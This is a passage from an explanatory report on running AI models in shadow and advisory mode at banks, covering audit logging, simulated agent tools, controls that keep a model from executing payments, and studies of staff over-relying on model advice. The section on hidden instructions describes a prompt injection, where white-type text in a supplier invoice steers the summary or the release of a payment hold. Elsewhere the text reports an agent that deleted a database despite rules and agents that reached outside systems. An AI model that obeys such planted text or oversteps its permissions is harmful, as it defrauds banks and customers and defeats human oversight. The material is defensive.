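| Outcome | Fraudulent, legitimate or not yet known, with the date | Finding out which decision was right |

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends recording the model together with everything it depends on, including feature definitions and data transformations. For a generative model, that also means recording the prompt, any documents the model retrieved and the exact version the vendor supplied.

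The rules around the model change too. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. It links each request to the rules in force at the time, so an auditor can replay an old request under the old rules and get the same decision. This works because the software is deterministic. A generative model may produce a different output when rerun, so the bank has to keep the original.

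The explanations in the log need some caution, because they show what the system produced but not necessarily why the score was high. Abolfadl's system saves the explanation when it makes the decision, which prevents anyone from inventing a better one later. But an early version drafted a report for the authorities with the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The template was written for cases with specific suspicious payments to list, and this case had none.

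The log also needs protection from people who want the model to succeed. A hash chain makes it harder to quietly delete an embarrassing mistake. A hash function turns any record into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

*hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)*

Here *Rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and ‖ means joining the two. If someone alters record 400, a check will show that its fingerprint no longer matches. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that a person with full control of the store could recalculate the whole chain. The bank should therefore sign the fingerprints or keep a recent one where that person can't change it.

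Because the records are chained, adding a decision or outcome to an old one would look like tampering. The bank can instead add each as a new record with the same case identifier.

### Adding the real decision and the outcome

The incumbent decision usually arrives within minutes, but the payment system, fraud desk and ledger may each use a different reference for the same payment. If the bank drops payments it can't match, it may lose mainly the unusual ones. Monzo dealt with a related problem when it tested a model that searches support chats for customers at risk of harm. Monzo's *Accelerating Safeguarding Support for our Most Vulnerable Customers with Machine Learning* explains that the bank redesigned its event data to cover both the cases staff had escalated and those the model would have escalated, so it could compare the two before the model affected any customers.

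Outcomes take longer, since a customer may not notice a fraud for days or weeks. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) follows a standard set-up for fraud experiments that allows seven days for outcomes to arrive. If every fraud at the example bank took exactly seven days to be reported, and the bank evaluated the model on day 60 by treating every payment without a fraud report as legitimate, it would misclassify the 350 frauds from the last seven days, out of 3,000 in total. The bank needs to wait at least another week, and longer if customers report fraud slowly.

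Abolfadl records the date of the fraud verdict separately from the date of the payment, so that a model never trains on a verdict that nobody had yet reached. The two dates also let the bank distinguish "no fraud" from "no answer yet". If the rules stopped a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent, which creates the problem of selective labels.

A bank can measure a shadow model's accuracy sooner if staff check a sample of its decisions. nlathia describes a system for automatic customer replies that ran in shadow and sent some of its decisions to staff for review. The team had measures of its accuracy within days. In a bank, the reviewers should not be the staff who decide the payments under review.

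### When the model changes during the run

A vendor that hosts a model can update it without changing the model's name. If this happens on day 25 of a 60-day shadow run, the bank's results come from two different models.

Even a small technical change can affect a model's decisions. Abolfadl converted a model to another file format, which changed its scores by less than one ten-millionth on average. But in a test on 303,129 payments, the number of alerts rose 12 per cent, from 6,458 to 7,232, because the alert threshold was extremely low and rounding pushed some scores over it. A similar increase at the example bank would add 60 holds a day. The size of the effect depends on how many scores lie near the threshold, so the bank has to compare decisions as well as average scores.

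Banks also change their own systems often. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report in *Screen Before You Serve* that the Brazilian digital bank Nubank went through ten versions of a customer-service agent in 212 days, about one every three weeks. Across the four versions they studied, the underlying model changed from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2. These changes were deliberate, but at that pace a 60-day run would cover nearly three versions.

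The bank can ask the vendor to keep the model version unchanged during the run and can log the version identifier with each response. It should also run the same few hundred old cases every night to detect model changes that the identifier doesn't show. With a generative model, it first has to measure how much the answers vary from night to night without an update. If the model changes on day 25, the bank should analyse the periods before and after separately. The later period would contain only about 1,750 of the 3,000 frauds.

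### Simulated tools for agentic systems

An agentic system may call a tool to place a hold and then decide what to do next based on the reply. In a shadow run, the bank can't let the hold go through. But if the bank returns an error, the agent may try again or give up, and the log will show only how the agent behaves when its tools fail.

The bank therefore needs software between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a hold, this software records the request and stops it from reaching the payment system. A simulator then replies "hold placed" in the real tool's format, and the agent continues. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) simulated 281 tools from a company's production systems this way, with a language model writing the replies. Connecting the agents to the live tools would have risked unintended changes to customers'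 data, and those tools limit how many requests they accept.

The simulator has to keep a record of what the agent has done. If the agent places a hold and then checks the payment, a fixed reply might still show the payment as released. Monzo's *Engineering the Future of Customer Operations* describes a simulated environment in which a card the agent has blocked shows as blocked in later requests. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a language model writes each simulated tool as a program, which can check that a calendar exists before adding an event to it. A bank's version could reject a hold on a payment that doesn't exist. Such a program is likely to be more consistent than a language model that generates each reply, but it can only reproduce behaviour that its designers recorded or thought of.

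Tools that only read data may not need a simulator. Alcobaça and colleagues, for example, let knowledge base searches stay live. But some lookups have side effects, such as a credit check that is recorded on an applicant's file. A live lookup can also contradict the simulation. If the agent places a simulated hold on a payment, the real payment system will still show that the payment went out, so the simulator has to add the agent's simulated actions to the real data.

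Tests with simulated tools miss some failures. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't test how the bank's underlying systems behave or how quickly they respond. An agent might request a hold two seconds after the payment has gone out and still get "hold placed" from the simulated tool, when the real system would have rejected the request.

Conversations are also difficult to shadow because the customer is replying to the bank's staff, not to the shadow agent. If the staff member asks for an invoice and the agent would have asked for a phone call, the customer's next message won't fit the agent's request. Monzo had this problem when it replayed old conversations, so it began using language models to play the customers. Simulated customers can be unrealistic. At Nubank, 89 per cent of real conversations contained no more than 50 words from the customer, compared with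 22 per cent of simulated ones.

For an agent, the log should therefore record every tool request and reply, and label each reply as live or simulated. It should also mark where the agent's actions first differed from the bank's, because after that point at least part of the case was no longer real.

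## The argument that the model cannot reach execution

Banks, suppliers and researchers often say, usually in a sentence or two, that an AI model only advises and cannot move money. This claim depends on logins, networks, other programs, staff and future changes, and a mistake about any one of them can make it false.

### What banks and suppliers say

*Beyond Churn*, by Chopra, Xu and colleagues at Royal Bank of Canada (2026), describes a model that predicts which clients will move money to another institution within 90 days. According to the paper, the system "does not deny services, block transactions, or initiate automated client action". Employees see a ranked list of clients and decide whom to contact.

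FIS, which runs core banking systems for banks, and the AI developer Anthropic make a similar claim about an agent that investigates money laundering. Anthropic's head of financial services said that "every decision stays with the investigator", according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Anthropic Collaborate to Enable Agent-First Banks*. In the same press release, the chief executive of FIS said that every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists".

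Alvarez & Marsal's *Rewiring Finance* gives banks a rule for modernising their systems, "the core posts; the intelligence layer decides", and presents it as a way to innovate without risking the balance sheet. The rule may well protect the ledger software from a faulty model, but it doesn't protect the money, because the core posts whatever the intelligence layer decides. That layer has an execution right even if it never writes a ledger entry. Alvarez & Marsal also don't mean it to stay advisory, since they advise most institutions to aim for human-assisting or controlled automatic decisions in a few areas within 12 to 24 months.

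The term "shadow mode" can mislead in a similar way. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use it for a trial in which an AI agent acts live and only their control software is in shadow, judging the agent's actions without blocking them. When a supplier uses the term, a bank should ask which component is in shadow.

Most banks seem to prefer advisory uses for now. An American Bankers Association survey, reported in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), found that banks are prioritising low-risk uses that support human judgement, such as document review, over autonomous decisions. But PYMNTS's *Banks Shift AI From Chatbots to Autonomous Money Movement* describes agents in compliance queues and payment routing that already start tasks and move money. How banks generally use AI is therefore weak evidence about any one system.

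### The argument in five premises

None of these statements explains why the model can't reach execution. A complete argument needs five premises:

1. The model holds no credential that can post to the core ledger.
2. No network route leads from the model's environment to an interface that can post.
3. No other program acts on the model's output.
4. No person passes the output on without judging it.
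5. All of this stays true after every change.

"Post" here also includes placing or releasing a hold and other binding actions. If all five premises are true, the model can affect the ledger only through a person's judgement. In a silent shadow run, that path must be closed too.

The premises don't all carry the same weight. Let *C* mean that the model has a credential that can post, *R* that it has a route, *P* that some program acts on its output, and *H* that some person relays its output without judging it. The output reaches execution if

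*(C and R) or P or H*.

To act directly, the model needs both a credential and a route. If the bank withholds both, one control still blocks the model when the other fails. The bank has no such backup if a program starts placing holds based on the model's scores, or if an analyst starts approving whatever the model recommends.

Even the second line of defence is weaker than the formula suggests, because one mistake can defeat both controls. For example, if an engineer installs the shadow model on the old fraud engine's server to save money, the model may be able to use both the server's stored key and its connection to the payment system.

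### Keeping credentials away from the model

The main control is least privilege. The bank gives the model its own login, which can only read the copied data. Lorikeet, which sells AI customer support to banks, calls the line between retrieving data and changing an account the "read-versus-write boundary" and recommends a separately approved permission for crossing it. In its example, an agent that replaces lost cards doesn't need permission to move funds.

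Gong and colleagues go further and argue that a model should have no standing authority to transact. This is easy to arrange in a shadow run, since the bank never has to grant even temporary authority.

An auditor should start with the login's effective permissions, including those it inherits from groups, because the design document may list only what the engineers meant to grant. She can then use the model's credential to try to post one cent between two test accounts on a copy of the system, and check that the core rejects and logs the attempt. She should repeat the test on every interface that can post, because a core that rejects the request through its API may still accept it in an overnight file.

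Inherited permissions are a common way for this control to fail. Suppose the model's login belongs to a group called "fraud tools", which in March can only read. In May, an administrator lets the group place holds because the old fraud engine needs to. The model can now place holds too, although nobody has changed its settings. The bank can prevent this by keeping the model's login out of groups and comparing its effective permissions with an approved list every night.

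A related problem arises when engineers let several programs share a service account, which is a login for a program. If the shadow model shares the old fraud engine's account, it gets the engine's power to place holds. The ledger's log will also show the same name for both programs, so an auditor can't tell which one placed a hold. Gong and colleagues call for a separate identity for each running agent, with control over who has its keys.

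In October 2026, several large American banks were dealing with customers who gave their passwords to personal AI agents. An agent that logs in this way has the same permissions as the customer, and the bank's systems can't tell the two apart, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup don't permit such logins but let customers share read-only data through approved services. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money.

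Those agents worked for customers, but an assistant in a fraud analyst's browser could use her permissions in the same way. If it can click buttons while she is logged in, it can release a payment without any credential of its own. The bank should therefore establish that the model can't use anyone's credential, because showing that it holds none doesn't rule this out.

Some designs give a model a powerful credential and instruct it in the prompt not to use that credential. Gong and colleagues object that the model or the software around it can bypass such an instruction if it also controls the path to execution. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) mentions an agent from Cursor, a coding tool, that deleted a company's database despite rules against destructive actions. A read-only login would have prevented the deletion regardless of how the agent interpreted its instructions.

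### Closing the routes

The second control is to separate the model's network from the systems that can act. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide an agent's surroundings into four zones. The planner zone, which may contain a language model, is treated as untrusted. The context zone supplies identities, data classifications and approved sources. The governance zone applies fixed rules to each proposed action. The execution zone holds the tools that change things, and it acts only on an explicit decision from the governance zone. For a shadow run, the bank can leave out the connection to the real execution zone.

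The strictest form of separation is one-way transfer, in which a device lets data into the model's environment and physically can't carry any back. In change-data capture, the program that reads the database's log has to confirm what it has fetched, so it can't run on the receiving side of a one-way link. The bank can run it on the production side and send its output across the link. Because the shadow environment can't send a request for lost events, the bank has to check the sequence numbers for gaps.

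Advisory use needs a return path from the model, because the analyst has to see the result. The bank can limit this path to a case identifier, a score between 0 and 1 and a reason code from a fixed list. Free text from a generative model won't fit that format. The analyst's screen should display such text as plain text, so that her browser doesn't run code or load links in it.

Separate keys provide some protection if a route opens by mistake. The posting interface can require each request to be digitally signed with a key that never leaves the execution zone. It would then reject any request that reached it from the model's environment.

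An auditor can check the separation by reading the firewall rules and trying to connect from the model's environment to every posting interface. She can also compare a record of every address the environment contacted during the run with the short list it should have needed.

These tests can miss an indirect route. Suppose the model's environment can write only to a shared file store. A reporting server reads from that store, and a nightly job copies the server's files into the folder from which the core loads its batch. A file the model writes could then reach the core, even though the model has no direct connection to it. The auditor can look for such routes by drawing an arrow for every connection the bank permits and following the arrows from the model's environment. If they lead to a posting interface, the bank has to remove a connection or add a check that stops the model's files before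 they reach the interface.

A supplier's access can add routes to execution that don't appear on the bank's system diagram. If the supplier hosts the model, the bank sends it data and receives answers over a connection that the supplier partly controls. The supplier's engineers may also have remote access to the bank's systems to fix faults. The bank can limit this access to agreed repairs, record what the engineers do and keep the support login separate from the model's.

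The FIS agent shows why this is difficult. The Paypers reports that it gathers evidence from a bank's core systems, which either FIS or the bank may operate. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the agent can post transactions. But where FIS runs both the agent and the core, the separation between them is within FIS's own systems, and the bank can't inspect it as it would its own firewall. The bank would need FIS's test results or the right to send in an auditor.

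In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached real outside systems from misconfigured tests, including one at OpenAI described in The Blaze. Before giving the model any live data, a bank should therefore test the isolation it has declared.

### Finding every program that uses the output

A logged score has no effect by itself, but any program that can read the log can act on it. The bank therefore needs a consumer inventory, which lists every program, report, dashboard and group of staff that receives the model's output and what each does with it.

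In the system that Chopra and colleagues describe, an internal API supplies the predictions to a dashboard and to a conversational agent that answers employees' questions. An inventory of the programs that use the predictions would start with those two. Suppose the marketing department later connected a tool that read the same API and automatically offered a better savings rate to every client with a high score. The bank would then be acting automatically on the model's output, although nobody had changed the model or given it new permissions.

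Downstream automation can be much harder to notice. A shadow fraud score might go into a customer table that analysts use for research. If another team later trains a credit model on every column in the table, the fraud score can start to affect who gets a loan. The credit team may not know that the column came from a model the bank never approved for decisions.

Inventories are also hard to keep up to date. *AI Trust OS* points out that a developer can connect a new AI service with a single request, while reviewing and registering it takes far longer, and concludes that inventories of AI systems are always incomplete and out of date. Lists of the programs that use a model's output are likely to have the same problem if people compile them by hand.

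The bank can largely avoid this by having the output store reject every reader by default and giving a program its own login only once it is in the inventory. An auditor can then compare the inventory with the store's access log. If the inventory lists four readers and the log shows five, she can investigate the unlisted one.

Copies are still a problem, because an authorised reader can export the scores to a spreadsheet and the log won't show who opens the spreadsheet. To find copies, the bank can add an invented case with an unusual score, such as 0.731902, and search its other systems for that number. In a silent shadow run, it can also switch off the output for an hour, since no live process should need it. If a nightly report or a payment job fails, the bank has found a use of the output it didn't know about.

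Neither test will find everything, because the scores may have been rounded before someone copied them, or a program may use them only once a quarter. Gong and colleagues similarly warn that the records in their own design can't prove that nothing happened outside the system. They want independent staff to test whether the records are complete.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model may treat text in a document as an instruction, even if the text comes from an outsider. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the case of the $250,000 wire, the new supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white type to describe the supplier as a long-standing partner. A person reading the invoice wouldn't notice it.

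The effect depends on where the output goes. In a silent shadow run, the log gets a false entry. In advisory use, the analyst reads a false summary and may release the payment. If the model is an agent with a tool for releasing holds, the instruction could be to release the hold directly. Gong and colleagues cite tests in which text from outside sources hijacked agents during realistic tasks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the American bank supervisor is particularly concerned about prompt injection where agents can reach sensitive information or execute transactions.

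A hidden instruction may let an outsider use whatever permissions the model already has, though it doesn't give the model new ones. This weakens a common defence of loose permissions, that the model has no reason to misuse them, because the supplier may have one.

Filtering documents for suspicious text helps, but a filter can miss an instruction in an unfamiliar form. It is safer for the bank to assume that an outsider could have written anything the model produces after reading an outside document. For each program that receives the model's output, the bank can then ask whether it would let the supplier write to that program directly. A bank wouldn't let a supplier write database commands, so no program should run the model's text as a command. Where the text goes to an analyst, the screen can show beside it facts from the bank's own records, which the invoice can't alter, such as "first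 payment to this supplier".

### Relying on a person's judgement

In advisory use, the model's output is supposed to reach someone who can act on it, so the argument depends on that person judging the case for herself. The bank can require her to open the file before deciding and to record a reason in her own words. An auditor can check how long she spent on each case and how often she disagreed with the model. These records are only indirect evidence of independent judgment, since an analyst may spend four minutes on a file without questioning the recommendation. Experiments are needed to find out how staff respond to such advice.

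Deloitte warns that employees may rubber-stamp an agent's output, especially in high-volume work or where its explanations are unclear. Training staff and reducing their caseload may help with carelessness, but even a careful analyst can go wrong if the model filters the information she sees.

According to The Paypers, the FIS agent assembles the complete evidence package when a case opens, to cut investigations from days to minutes. The investigator still makes the decision. Anthropic says that every conclusion links back to its source data, so she can check what is in the package, but she can't tell from the links what the agent left out. If it missed a second account that received the same money, she could check every link and still clear the customer. The bank could test for such gaps by having another investigator collect the evidence for a sample of cases without the agent.

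People also cannot judge a case that never reaches them. In the tests by Chopra and colleagues, the 5 per cent of cases with the highest scores included 78.7 per cent of those in which clients later moved money. A team that reviewed only that list would have missed about a fifth of the cases in which clients moved money. The researchers warn users that a client's absence from the list is no evidence that the client will stay. In client retention, missing a case means not making a phone call, but in a fraud queue that releases unreviewed payments, it could mean letting a fraudulent transfer through.

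### After every change

A test shows that a route was closed on the day of the test. The bank then changes its software, permissions and procedures, and any of these changes could open a route. Suppose it makes 40 relevant changes a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the model a way to reach execution. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake after *n* changes is

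*1 − 0.999ⁿ*.

The chance of at least one such mistake is about 8 per cent in a 60-day shadow run with 80 changes, and 38 per cent over a year with 480 changes. If the bank repeats its tests after each change and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed in a year falls to about 5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a model that stays in "temporary" shadow for a year needs more than its original approval.

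The usual safeguard is change control, which requires someone other than the person proposing a change to review and approve it. The reviewer needs to know what the system looked like before the change. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm, gave examples of useful evidence for high-risk uses in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. They include the system's boundary, the versions of the model and its components, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, the ways one component can delegate to another, and the points where a person must approve. A bank could record these details at the start of the run and compare them with a new record after each change. It would then need to repeat the attempt to post if it had added a tool, for example, or the test with hidden instructions if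 it had added a data source.

The hardest changes to control are those the bank doesn't make itself. Cognizant's *AI Foundation platforms and models in banking* describes software suppliers adding AI models of their own choosing to products that banks already used. As a result, according to Cognizant, nobody at the bank has ever fully mapped these models. Cognizant sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in making it sound serious. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, likewise argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision methods they didn't design and can't inspect.

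An AI feature in an existing product can bypass most of the controls above. Suppose a case-management product has placed and released fraud holds on analysts' instructions for years, and an update adds a feature that releases holds it classifies as low-risk. The product already has the credential and network route it needs, so the update requires no new permission or firewall rule, and the bank may log it as a routine upgrade. Meanwhile, the bank has been closely monitoring a shadow model that runs in its own environment and can't release holds.

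The bank's contract can require suppliers to announce AI features and deliver them switched off. The bank then has to check that they are off, for instance by giving the updated product an easy case in a test system and seeing whether it acts. The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* reports that Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of the financial software company Wealth.com, suggests asking every supplier what its agent can do without a person's approval. The question is worth repeating after each update, because the answer may have changed.

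Emergencies can also undo the separation. Suppose the old fraud engine fails on a Friday afternoon, leaving thousands of payments waiting, and a manager tells an engineer to connect the shadow model's scores to the payment system until Monday. The model now decides which real payments go through, though nobody has approved it for that use. Gong and colleagues advise firms to specify their fallback procedures before an outage, including who may authorise them, because staff may otherwise improvise a way around the controls. The bank's plan might send the waiting payments to a manual queue and rule out using the shadow scores.

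Model updates also matter, even if they don't change any permissions, because a new version may write more persuasive summaries or follow hidden instructions more readily. Steptoe reports that the OCC thinks validating a system once may not be enough if it changes through model updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications. The National Law Review lists changes and gradual widening of a system's use among the things examiners may consider.

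### What engineering can secure

Engineers can be nearly certain at a given moment that the credential is missing and the route is closed, because they can test both by checking whether the core accepts or refuses the one-cent posting. They can also control which programs read the output store directly, but finding copies of its contents takes repeated searches and some help from the staff who might have made them.

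Permission settings cannot make an analyst think for herself. Software can slow her down, require her to give reasons and measure how often she disagrees with the model, but the bank has to examine her decisions to find out whether she is judging the cases herself. Keeping all the premises true over time also depends on people, because someone has to recognise that a supplier's update or a weekend workaround is a change that needs testing.

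For a silent shadow run with a locked output store, a bank can therefore make a strong claim if it dates the claim and says what it tested. It might say that on 1 June attempts to post with the model's login failed on all of the core banking system's interfaces, that the model's environment had no route to them, and that only two named validators had read the scores. For advisory use, the bank can say with similar confidence that the model can't post by itself, but it can't say that the model has no effect on the ledger.

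## How staff act on a model's recommendations

In advisory use, a staff member sees the model's recommendation and decides whether to make the payment. If she judges each case for herself, the recommendation is one piece of evidence among others. If she approves every recommendation, the model in effect has the right to execute payments, even though its login can only read data. In most experiments, lenders and other professionals fall between these extremes. They follow some wrong advice and reject much correct advice, and a model can influence them even when they often override it.

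### Two opposite mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This leads people to accept wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject correct advice, often because they trust their own judgement more. A fraud analyst shows automation bias if she follows a model's recommendation to hold a payment even though the file clearly explains it. If she instead releases a fraudulent payment that the model flagged, because she thinks it flags too many, she shows algorithm aversion.

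*From Text to Trust* (2025) turns the two tendencies into rates:

*over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations*

*under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations*

Suppose a model makes 500 loan recommendations and 50 are wrong. Staff follow 20 of the wrong ones and reject 45 of the right ones, so over-reliance is 40 per cent and under-reliance is 10 per cent. The staff have caught 30 of the model's mistakes but added 45 of their own, so the bank makes 65 wrong decisions, when the model alone would have made 50.

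The over-reliance rate can exaggerate the model's influence, because some staff would have made the same mistake without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, corrects for this by counting only the cases where people without the AI got the answer right. Reviewers in that study caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice.

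### What lenders do with advice

Early experiments mostly used members of the public. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and studied how they used risk scores. According to the abstract of a later NeurIPS talk, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants in their experiments on lending and pretrial release who saw the scores showed additional bias in their decisions and became more risk-averse.

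The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake or expertise in the tasks and may have had little reason to check advice carefully. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of automation bias or none, so experiments with lending professionals are a better guide for a bank.

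In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The bankers chose between pairs of applicants for a small loan and earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had repaid in an earlier game. Some chose without AI, some with a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans.

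Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, but they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the gap in grades was large. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. Yet the generic model still affected the outcome. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, while those with the generic model discriminated against women, even though they had been told about its bias. They followed it no less than others followed the fair model. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that a model's bias stays out of a bank's decisions.

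The way a model's advice is presented also affects how accurately staff decide. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, each decide 60 applications taken from real loan records, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw the AI's estimated probability of repayment, while others saw only whether it was above a threshold. When the threshold was 50 per cent, specialists were 6 percentage points more accurate with this yes-or-no message than with no AI, and 4 points more accurate than with the full probability.

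One possible reason people do better with less information is that a precise score can lead them to count the same evidence twice. For example, a specialist might doubt an applicant's income and then see a score of 60 per cent. The score already takes the income into account, but she treats her doubt as new evidence and refuses the loan. If she saw only "above 50 per cent", she would be more likely to approve. That message could stand for any score from just over 50 up to 100, so it pushes her towards approval more strongly than a 60 would, though less strongly than a 95.

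Dreyfuss and Hoong chose a setting in which the specialists' own reading added nothing to the AI's prediction, so the best policy was to follow it. Even the yes-or-no message closed only 40 per cent of the gap between what people achieved with the full probability and what they could have achieved by making the best use of it. A new screen can change which loans a bank makes, even if the model and its permissions stay the same, so the bank should test the screen along with the model.

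### What staff know that the model does not

The main argument for advisory use is that staff can find out things that are missing from the model's data. For example, if a model that scores wires using past payments flags a $250,000 wire, an analyst can call the company and learn that the supplier's "new bank details" arrived by email that morning.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024. For each application, the AI recommended approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then held an online meeting of about half an hour with the applicant and made the final decision. The researchers measured the officer's contribution as

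*100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent*.

On average, the officers' changes raised the profit by about 0.2 per cent of the amount lent, but they reduced it on about 43 per cent of the loans.

The average gain of 0.2 per cent is uncertain because nobody saw how the borrowers would have behaved on the AI's terms. The researchers assumed they would have been just as likely to default. But the officers lent more than the AI recommended (161,846 yuan on average, against 126,947), charged less interest and gave borrowers about eight more months to repay. The AI's smaller loans might have defaulted less often, which would make the officers look better than they were. Its higher interest might have caused more defaults, which would have the opposite effect. Either effect could change the result because the gain is so small.

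Officers contributed more when their notes recorded facts such as family support for the borrower or an explanation for a lawsuit. The researchers estimated that each measure of such information was associated with a gain of about 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. Officers contributed less when they came from the borrower's home town, when they lagged behind colleagues in approvals, and at busy times. They also did worse when they asked for figures that the AI had already processed, which the researchers took as a sign of aversion to the AI. The measures of aversion and fatigue were associated with losses of about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, so these problems can easily cancel the benefit of local knowledge.

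Two other studies support letting staff make the final decision, at least in some settings. *Second Opinions* used data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff. Human review raised interest rates, and the increases predicted later defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found no sign that bankers with the final say at a large European savings bank made inefficient changes to the AI's investment advice.

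Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. Before buying a better fraud score, a bank could run the same comparison by giving some analysts the score and others more of the customer's history.

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) interviews Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan evaluation with a highly accurate algorithm. Evaluators improved decisions by correcting the algorithm's mistakes in a small set of cases, but made decisions worse when they disagreed with it frequently.

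### Whether explanations help

Lu also varied whether evaluators could see the main reasons for a recommendation. Seeing the reasons helped them override the algorithm in the right cases, though it did not make them override it much more often. Evaluators were more likely to override the algorithm when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, a model might recommend refusing an applicant for unstable income while listing ten years with one employer as a strength. These overrides mostly reduced wrongful refusals, without adding many loans that later defaulted.

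*From Text to Trust* tested different ways of presenting analyses written by a language model and found no significant difference between them in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an AI agent that investigated cases and wrote reasons for departing from a fraud classifier's output. The agent's coherent reasoning gave misplaced confidence and was not evidence of better judgement. The paper therefore recommends measuring reliance on a model's explanation separately from reliance on its output.

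Staff may also prefer not to read an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan asked participants to act as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. If a bank pays its lenders by results, few of them may therefore open the explanations it provides to expose bias.

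### Time for each case

The invented bank's model recommends 500 holds a day. One reviewer working eight hours without a break has about 58 seconds for each recommendation. At two minutes each, the reviews take 1,000 minutes, so the bank needs just over two full-time reviewers. If breaks and meetings leave each reviewer only six hours for cases, it needs nearly three.

Two minutes may be enough to compare the payment with earlier ones, but an analyst will rarely reach the company by telephone in that time. If the bank spent half an hour on every hold, as the Chinese lender does on each application, it would need 31 reviewers. This weakens the argument that staff have extra knowledge, because they often have to gather it first.

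The bank could have its reviewers spend more time on the riskiest holds. Two people have 960 minutes between them. If they spend ten minutes on each of the 50 riskiest holds, they have 460 minutes for the other 450, or about a minute each. The bank should then expect the model's recommendation to stand in most of those cases, and decide whether it can accept that. Payments also bunch together. If 200 holds arrive in the last hour before a cut-off, the same two people have 36 seconds for each.

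The effect of time pressure on reviewers is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but there were too few cases to be sure. The results suggested that people under pressure moved further towards the AI's wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that officers did worse at peak hours, which gives banks a more direct reason to worry.

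### How review becomes routine approval

A reviewer who starts out careful may become less so over time. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to argue that people have less incentive to make an effort as an AI gets better. As a result, a person working with a very good AI can get worse results than one working with a weaker AI that keeps them alert.

A loan reviewer who spends two minutes on each case gets through 240 recommendations a day. If one in 100 is wrong, she encounters two or three mistakes a day. If the supplier improves the model so that only one in 1,000 is wrong, she encounters one about every four days. Careful reading then almost never changes the outcome, and if she stops doing it, nobody will notice for a while.

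Fraud alerts instead encourage staff to reject the model's advice routinely. At the invented bank, at least 450 of the 500 payments the model recommends holding are legitimate. An analyst who releases all 500 without checking them will be right at least nine times in ten, but will release every fraudulent payment the model found.

Certavixx Technologies' *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, uses the term "oversight-decay risk" for human oversight that still exists formally but has become routine approval. It is plausible that oversight decays in this way, but the company offers no measurements.

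Reviewers' scrutiny can decline faster when disagreeing with a model takes even slightly more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Many approval screens create the same problem because the reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. A bank can ask for a short reason for either decision, or let the reviewer override first and explain later.

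### Measuring whether staff really review

The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. On its own, it says very little. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate. Then

*override rate = w × (1 − o) + (1 − w) × u*.

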